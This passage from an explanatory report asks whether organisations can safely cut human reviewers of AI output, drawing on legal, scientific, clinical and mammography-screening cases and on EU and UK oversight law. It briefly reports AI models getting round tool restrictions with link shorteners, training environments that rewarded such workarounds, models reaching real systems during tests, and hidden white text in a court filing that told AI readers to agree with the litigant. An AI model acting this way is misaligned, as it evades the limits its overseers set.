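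An agent can cause harm by giving bad advice, even if it takes no action itself. The AI Incident Database lists a March 2026 case in which an internal Meta agent reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. If an employee carried out the advice, a second engineer might have caught the problem before the data was exposed.

### Errors in court records

Opposing counsel and the judge can catch invented cases in a lawyer's brief, but in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a case in Georgia, nobody did so in time. Naito describes how the cases got past the lawyer who filed them and then past the trial court, which relied on them in its order. An appeals court vacated the order in June 2025. Until then, the invented cases had the authority of a court behind them, and it took an appeal to remove them.

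Opposing counsel may have the same weakness. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed briefs with citations that AI had invented, and none of the four lawyers had looked them up. The judge removed all four from the case in June 2026 and barred two of them from appearing in that federal district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Nobody knows how many invented cases remain in court records. *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake Cites* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists six US courts that noted false citations or quotations on 20 March 2026. Four cases involved lawyers' filings and two involved people representing themselves. According to the post, AI was the likely cause in all six, though a person could have made some of the errors. The post also notes that judges may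 miss invented material, or notice it without mentioning it, and that most state trial court decisions don't come with a detailed written order. An invented case that influenced one of those decisions could be almost impossible to trace.

An error can also remain in a filing after someone finds it. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley*, the Florida appeal described earlier, the court received the uncorrected draft although the lawyer said he had fixed it. In 2025, a defence lawyer in litigation involving the company MyPillow similarly said that another had "mistakenly filed" a draft. The judge wrote that the two had not properly explained the errors and fined each of them $3,000 (Michigan Public, 2025). Corrections can also introduce new errors. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation submitted a replacement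 for a brief with fake cases, and the replacement contained more of them.

By the lawyer's account, the review of the JMOR draft had worked, so another reviewer would not have helped. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. A filing system could do this by comparing the file going to court with the one the lawyer approved and refusing to send it if they differ. Someone would then have to check and approve any corrected version before it could go out.

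### Invented references in scientific papers

Conference peer review is a useful test of whether more reviewers help, because each paper already has several. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found them by scanning 4,841 papers and having its staff check each citation the software flagged. The citations came from 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, and three to five expert reviewers had passed each paper.

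*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) puts the figure higher, estimating that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies counted. *Phantom References* includes real works listed with substantially wrong authors, and it describes its cases as likely, while GPTZero's staff confirmed each of theirs by hand.

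The problem is growing. Half of the nearly 300 affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found came from the most recent conference they examined. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, verified 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. But AI may not be responsible for all invented references. *GhostCite* (2026) describes an untraceable reference in a USENIX Security paper from 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

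An invented reference wastes the time of anyone who looks for the source, and it can spread when other authors copy it without checking. It doesn't make the paper's experiment wrong, but it shows that nobody checked part of the paper, which is a reason to examine the rest more closely.

A sixth reviewer who doesn't look up references would miss invented ones just as the first five did. Russinovich and colleagues' automated checker costs about $0.04 a paper, so checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $212. People would still have to check what it flags. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks of 464 suspicious references confirmed only 30 as invented, though the researchers' strict standard may have excluded some that were. The check also has to come before publication. During final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics,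 found over 100 accepted papers with invented references, even though reviewers had already caught many others.

### What 1.47% means in a clinical summary

Studies of AI-written clinical notes often cite a 1.47% rate of hallucinations (statements with no support in the consultation) and a 3.45% rate of omissions. Naito gives these as shares of "cases", which could suggest that fewer than two notes in a hundred contain an invented statement. The original study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), measured hallucinations as a share of sentences in the notes and omissions as a share of sentences in the transcripts.

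Asgari and colleagues generated 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it. Dividing their totals by the number of notes gives a more useful picture:

| Error | Sentences affected | Rate | Average per note | Major errors per note |
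|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 3.8 | 0.64 |

On average, then, there were about 0.8 major errors per note. The share of notes with a major error may be lower than 80%, because some notes may have had several. Hallucinations were more often major than omissions were (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors.

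The average also includes some poor experimental setups. The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with 25 notes each, and one of these, which had the model break the transcript into separate facts before writing, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. Another experiment, with better instructions, still had 11 major errors in its 25 notes, of which 1 was a hallucination and 10 were omissions. Notes written by people are not a high standard for comparison, since earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found at least one error and four omissions in the average human note.

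These numbers describe errors that could harm a patient, and there is much less evidence on how many do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. It also gives reported hallucination rates of 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so the range may mix rates per sentence with rates per document.

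A second clinician would help if they had the transcript and time to compare it with the note, as the doctors in the study did. Better instructions may cost less than adding a reviewer. Between two of the experiments, changing the instructions cut major omissions from 24 to 10.

### One fault, many customers

Suppose 1,000 clinics each build their own letter-writing system, and each system has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in any month. About ten clinics will develop a fault each month. If all 1,000 instead use the same closed model, and that model has the same 1% chance, every clinic will develop the fault at once about once in eight years. The average number of faulty systems is the same, but in the second case patients can't go to an unaffected clinic for a second opinion, and a doctor who compares letters from two clinics may find the same mistake in both.

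Good evidence that faults can spread this way includes OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and its image bug of September 2026, both described earlier. The same behaviour can also appear in several models from one developer. Search Engine Journal reports that several Claude models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used link-shortening services to get around a limit on Anthropic's web tools.

A shared supplier can have the same effect without a shared model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, the three found in July and one found later, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models differed, but each had been told it was offline when it was not.

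Not every shared fault reaches everyone, however. In its worst hour, the 2025 server bug that misdirected requests to Claude Sonnet 4 affected only 16% of those requests. An obvious shared fault, like the one in GPT-4o, may also be easier to find because so many people can report it, and one repair then fixes it for everyone. There is less evidence about how much harm these faults did. In their accounts, the companies explain what went wrong with the models but don't report how many wrong letters or how much faulty code customers sent out in the meantime.

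For small faults, sharing results would help more than adding reviewers at each clinic. A clinic that checks 100 letters a week would need 23 weeks after a model change to check the 2,300 letters required in the earlier wrong-dose example. If 1,000 clinics pooled their results, each would need to check only two or three letters from before the change and as many from after it. The clinics would need to use the same definition of an error and know when the model changed.

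### Missed errors in AI safety research

AI systems now write much of the code that companies use to build and test new models, and they do a growing part of the research. An error in this work can affect many later results. Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives dangerous help in fewer than 3% of test conversations. The model does so in 40 of 1,000, or 4%, but an AI-written grading program overlooks half of the dangerous answers and reports 2%, so the model passes. Every model graded with the same program will look safer than it is, and comparing their scores won't reveal the problem.

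Errors in training can change the model itself. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. A training environment is a set of tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring rewards a workaround, the model learns to use workarounds elsewhere. It's unclear from the report whether people or AI systems built those environments.

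Human review doesn't cover all of this work. In the open-source AI projects described earlier, a fifth or more of pull requests had no formal review by anyone but their author. Anthropic's account of its security tests describes how review works when there is far too much material for people to read.

In July Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts for signs that Claude had reached real systems. It used an agent because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

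Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic may have designed its search with the known cases in mind. Claude was also checking the work of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

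Hiring people to read everything would have been unrealistic, because at one minute each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. A random sample would not have worked well in July either. Only six of the 141,000 test runs were part of the first three incidents, so a team that read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

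But the July search missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the transcripts that contained it, not because a reviewer misread them. In the formula for escaped errors, this is a failure of coverage. One person might have found the gap by comparing the list of tests that had internet access with the list of transcripts searched. Preparing for an outside review had much the same effect, because staff had to assemble the records again. A specific check would also help more than a larger team with the faulty grading program in the example above. Someone who read only the program's final report would see a score of 2% and no reason to doubt it, but could find dangerous answers by reading some of the conversations it marked as safe.

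## How can an organisation tell whether fewer reviewers are enough?

An organisation that cuts reviewers usually learns only about the errors that somebody later notices. To find out whether a smaller team is enough, it has to try the old and new arrangements on the same kind of work and look for the errors each one missed. A Swedish breast-screening trial did this with more than 100,000 women. Few organisations can run a similar trial, but they can plant errors, have two people review the same batch, or audit a random sample.

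### A trial of one radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after reading the scan without them. The radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

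*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how well the scores sorted the scans. In the AI group, 85% of the cancers that radiologists found were in the 7% of scans that scored 10. They found only six in the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7. An organisation that wants its remaining reviewers to read only the riskier half of its output needs similar evidence that it can identify that half.

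The number of readings fell by 44.3% in the interim analysis. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 scans an hour, but they didn't measure how long the readings took.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow after the scan, but others are already visible on it. Earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in about 20% to 30% of cases.

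MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers decided beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. They allowed at most 20% more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts of readings and detected cancers.

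| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial passed. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In absolute terms, the range runs from 70 fewer per 100,000 women to 28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. This does not establish a reduction, though some coverage reported one, including The ASCO Post's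 *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped those women, or some of the cancers may never have caused any harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

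### Why the result is informative

Two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers that the new method missed, which the researchers could not have counted from the radiologists' findings alone. The control group showed how many misses to expect under the old method. Meta has announced that its moderation systems make fewer mistakes than people, but it has not published how it tested those systems.

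The researchers also decided in advance what result would let them stop the trial early. After 80,000 women had joined, they could halt it if radiologists with AI were not finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

None of this required access to the software's weights, but the software did have to stay the same during the trial. The interim and 2025 analyses both name Transpara version 1.7.0, as does *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), a report on the final analysis. This suggests the version was fixed throughout. A hospital can therefore validate a closed system, as long as it knows which version it is running and can keep using that version.

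### What the trial leaves open

MASAI cut the number of readings per scan, but a radiologist still read every scan. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did. That result covers only cancers found at screening, not interval cancers.

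The trial also removed most second readings at the same time as it gave radiologists risk scores and marks from the AI. An older meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. Among the 53,043 women in the AI group, that difference would be about 23 cancers. The AI seems to have more than made up for this loss, but MASAI doesn't support a company dropping its second reviewers without putting anything in their place.

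All the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one make of scanner, and most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Results may differ elsewhere. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports such differences between scanners. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service. The software had passed its test on stored scans, but when the researchers ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, the new scans differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a scan.

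### Do reviewers lose skill when they work with AI?

A cut in reviewers that looks safe in its first year could become unsafe if the remaining reviewers get worse at spotting errors by themselves. MASAI couldn't test this because its 16 radiologists went on reading scans without AI about half the time. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

That arrangement could have made the AI look better than it was, if working with it had weakened the radiologists' unaided reading and so caused them to miss more cancers in the control group. There is little sign of this, because they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, about the rate the screening programme had before. Lång and colleagues do warn that over-reliance could grow later, once doctors have read that the AI is safe.

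The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

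A fall of six percentage points is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The doctors detected about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before.

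A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
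|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the trial can't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and their group was still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

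Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on it, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

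The Polish arrangement is more relevant to an organisation that cuts reviewers, because its staff will keep working with AI and will occasionally have to manage without it, for example during an outage or when a case falls outside what the AI can handle. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform unassisted, though nobody has yet tested whether such audits make care safer. The audits would have to cover whole teams, because detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power takes about 820 colonoscopies in each period, more than most doctors could do in three months.

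### Planting errors

The people who do the work see one case at a time, so they are badly placed to judge how many errors get through. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

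An organisation can plant known errors in the output and count how many its reviewers miss. Airports have done this for years with a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can see how often each screener catches the planted threats, and screeners practise finding things they might otherwise never see.

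A hospital can plant errors in letters in a similar way, but it has to be more careful. The artificial gun disappears from the screen after the test, but a wrong dose stays in the letter until it is removed. The system therefore needs to keep a list of the planted errors and hold back every letter that contains one until it has restored the original text.

Suppose an organisation plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 26, or 65%. With only 40 errors, chance could easily have affected the result, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. If reviewers caught 104 of 160, the estimate would still be 65%, but the interval would narrow to 57–72%.

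The organisation should plant errors across all of its output, including output that nobody is due to read. The share of planted errors caught then measures coverage and detection together (c × d in the formula for escaped errors). If an AI checker also reads the output, it should be given the same planted errors, so that the test covers the whole review process.

The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Suppose 20 of the 40 planted errors were wrong doses, of which reviewers caught 18, and 20 were missing symptoms, of which they caught 8. They caught 65% overall, but if four out of five real errors are missing symptoms, they will catch only about half of the real errors. The planted errors should include some that the AI checker fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small British eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers looked at scans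 with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Planting too many errors will make reviewers look better than they are, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If 1% of letters are wrong, planting 40 errors in 1,000 letters raises the error rate to about 5%. Spreading the same 40 over 4,000 letters raises it only to about 2%, but the test takes four times as long.

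### Two reviewers and one batch

Planted errors can only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of problems that somebody thought to plant. An organisation can estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss by asking two of them to check the same batch independently and comparing the errors they find.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24, or 75%. If the first reviewer catches 75% of all errors, then 30 is 75% of the total, and the batch contains 40. The general formula is

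estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

In this example, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors. Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so both missed about 4. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45 through chance alone.

More seriously, the method assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap more than they should, and the estimate is too low. Suppose a batch has 50 errors, each reviewer catches 70% of them, and the correlation between their misses is 0.25. Both reviewers will miss about 7 errors, but the formula will estimate only about 2. Neither reviewer can detect some kinds of error, such as a symptom missing from a letter when they have no recording to compare it with. Another 20 errors of that kind wouldn't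 change the estimate.

It is safest to treat the estimated number of escaped errors as a minimum. If even that minimum is too high, the organisation shouldn't cut reviewers.

The reviewers also have to work without seeing each other's results. In MASAI's double readings, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region, so their agreement wouldn't have been suitable for this calculation. An AI checker can be one of the two reviewers if neither sees the other's results.

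### Auditing a random sample

An audit directly measures how many errors get through. The organisation takes a random sample of the outputs it has already released, whether or not anyone reviewed them, and has someone check each one slowly against the original sources.

If the auditor checks a random sample of 300 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If 1% of outputs were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need to check 3,000 outputs and find no errors. At 4.5 minutes each, 300 letters take 22.5 hours and 3,000 take 225 hours, and a careful audit would probably be slower.

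This assumes that the auditor misses nothing. An auditor who catches only 60% of errors and finds none in 300 outputs has shown only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Planting a few known errors among the outputs would give a rough idea of how much to adjust the figure.

A clean audit can rule out a very high rate of uncaught errors, but it is a poor way to compare two staffing levels. The organisation in the earlier example produces 1,200 outputs a day, 24 of them wrong. With 24 reviewers, 0.8% of its outputs go out with an uncaught error. With 12 reviewers who spend half as long on each output, about 1.3% do. To detect that difference reliably, the organisation would have to audit about 7,400 outputs under each arrangement. It would need only about 70 seeded errors under each, because the detection rate falls from 60% to 37%, a much easier difference to detect.

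Audits are still worth doing alongside seeded errors, because an auditor can come across a kind of mistake that nobody thought of planting.

### Which result should stop a cut?

The organisation should choose its limit before it sees any results, as in the MASAI trial. Otherwise, a manager who has budgeted for the savings can easily decide that a slightly worse result is acceptable.

In a non-inferiority test, the organisation has to show that the new team is not much worse than the old one. A small test can't show this, and an inconclusive result is a reason not to cut reviewers. A common mistake is to cut them because a test found "no significant difference" between the two teams. A small enough test will nearly always find that, since it can detect only a huge change.

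Suppose the organisation with 24 reviewers wants to keep 12 and add an AI checker. At present 9.6 errors escape each day. If it borrows MASAI's margin and accepts at most 20% more, up to 11.5 may escape, so the new arrangement has to stop at least 52% of the errors. It plants 40 errors, and the new arrangement catches 26. At 65% this looks better than the old team's 60%, but the true figure could be as low as 50%, so the cut should wait. If the new arrangement catches 104 of 160, the lowest plausible figure is 57%, and the cut can go ahead. (This treats the old team's 60% as known. If that figure also comes from a test, the organisation needs more planted errors.)

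An organisation can rule out some cuts without testing them. For example, if it halved the team and had the remaining reviewers read a random half of the output, with nothing else added, 75% more errors would go uncaught.

A 20% margin may be far too large for errors that could kill someone, so those need their own limit. A new arrangement could also pass overall by catching more wrong doses while missing more omissions than the old team did. If omissions matter to patients, the organisation should not cut reviewers in that case either. It should also hold off if an audit finds a serious error of a kind that the planted errors didn't cover, at least until it knows how common that kind of error is.

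Testing whether fewer reviewers are enough is much easier while the full team is still employed. The organisation can randomly assign each day's outputs to the old or the new arrangement, as the MASAI trial did with women's scans, and return to the old one if the results are bad. Once it has dismissed half the team, it has no comparison group and may not be able to rehire the people who knew the work.

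### When the model changes

A result of 65% applies only to the combination of model, harness, checker and reviewers that was tested. A new model may make different mistakes, and the same reviewers may catch a larger or smaller share of them. The new model may also change which outputs look risky, so that more of the errors are in outputs nobody reads.

Lång and colleagues expected this problem with mammography software. They planned to store the trial's scans so that researchers could run new versions of the software on them and compare the results with what later happened to the women. A clinic can do the same with recordings of staged consultations. Rerunning stored cases is a good test of the software, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new version's scores and marks. To find that out, the organisation has to repeat the tests with people, using seeded errors that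 resemble the new model's mistakes.

The provider of a hosted model can change it without telling anyone, so the organisation may not know when its result no longer applies. Even announced changes can come before the organisation can finish testing. An organisation that plants 40 errors a month needs four months to reach 160, and it can't combine results from before and after a change of model. A clinic whose vendor used OpenAI's "chat-latest" name would have had to start again three times between August and November 2026.

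## Do laws requiring human oversight make it work?

None of the main laws on human oversight explicitly requires an organisation to run such tests before it cuts reviewers. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems, and data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. New US state laws apply to the developers of the strongest models, not to the organisations that check the output.

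### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks students' work, as the AI grader in the Greek experiment did. They don't generally apply to a lawyer's drafting tool or a coding agent, and they would probably apply to a clinic's letter-writing software only if it were part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

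Article 14 is mostly about the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, or specify measures for the deployer, which is the organisation using it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to do five things:

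| Clause | What they must be able to do | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | The provider changes the model or discloses little about it |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness doesn't reliably help people catch errors |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The service hides or summarises the reasoning |
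| 14(4)(d) | Ignore, override or reverse the output | They have no time, or nothing to check the output against |
| 14(4)(e) | Stop the system safely | An agent acts before anyone reads its output |

An inspector can test the last two powers fairly easily, for example by checking that a stop button works. The clause on automation bias is much weaker, since it requires only that people remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it. Awareness may not be enough, as the Greek teachers distrusted AI and still deferred to its harsh marks. A provider might also argue that a warning on the screen is enough to comply.

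The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. With a hosted system, some of the most useful records may stay with the provider.

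*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn hiring managers about over-reliance, but the employer decides whether each manager gets 20 applications a day or 200. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

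### When the high-risk rules start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates, but many guides still give the original one. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

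A system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether the rules apply to an existing hosted product could depend on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

The same regulation weakened a duty that is not limited to high-risk systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, which is an easier requirement to meet.

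### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

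A company can also avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision, but European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a "token review" doesn't count. The EU's top court went further in 2023, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee sign a loan refusal may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction.

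In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that the authority found no meaningful human involvement, which Uber disputes. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority treated the decisions as fully automated, so the case doesn't settle how good a human review has to be.

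The UK replaced its version of GDPR Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says reviewers should apply its criteria for meaningful involvement to every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

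This in effect requires people to review every decision in any group that an organisation wants to treat as human. In the staffing example, the best option for 12 reviewers was to read only the riskier half of the output. If the outputs were significant decisions about people, the organisation would have to treat the unread half as automated and provide the legal safeguards. The guidance doesn't specify what share of errors the reviewers must catch.

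The ICO found that most employers it examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making some of them. In one case, a manager trained to review every score read the "green" candidates' answers but only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented this when they had many applications. Software may therefore be deciding which candidates to reject, even when a person chooses whom to hire.

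Reviewers can also fail one of the criteria without being careless. They are supposed to take account of the data behind a decision, but some of that data may be hidden from them. Hopkins describes a Connecticut case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid white text on a white background in court filings. Most of the text was instructions for any AI system reading the documents to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide the filing, so the text had no effect. In an office that did use AI, a reviewer looking at the same page would not have seen what influenced the output.

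In 2019 the ICO suggested identifying token reviews by looking for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Agreement alone is a poor test. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and overrides no correct decisions will still agree with the system 98.8% of the time, compared with 100% for one who approves everything. Planting errors would distinguish the two reviewers much more clearly.

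UK organisations may get firmer rules later. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, but according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, it probably won't take effect until 2027.

### No required detection rate

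These European and UK rules contain very few numbers that an organisation could use to decide how many reviewers it needs:

| Measure | Nearest wording | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | "effectively overseen by natural persons" (Article 14) | None |
| Review load | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (Article 14) | None |
| Number of reviewers | "at least two natural persons" (Article 14) | Two, for one type of system |
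| Coverage | Reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision (ICO draft) | 100%, if the decisions are to count as human |

The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most obvious uses of the technology, where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule also doesn't limit how many matches the same two people may have to check. If the wrong person closely resembles the suspect, both reviewers may make the same mistake.

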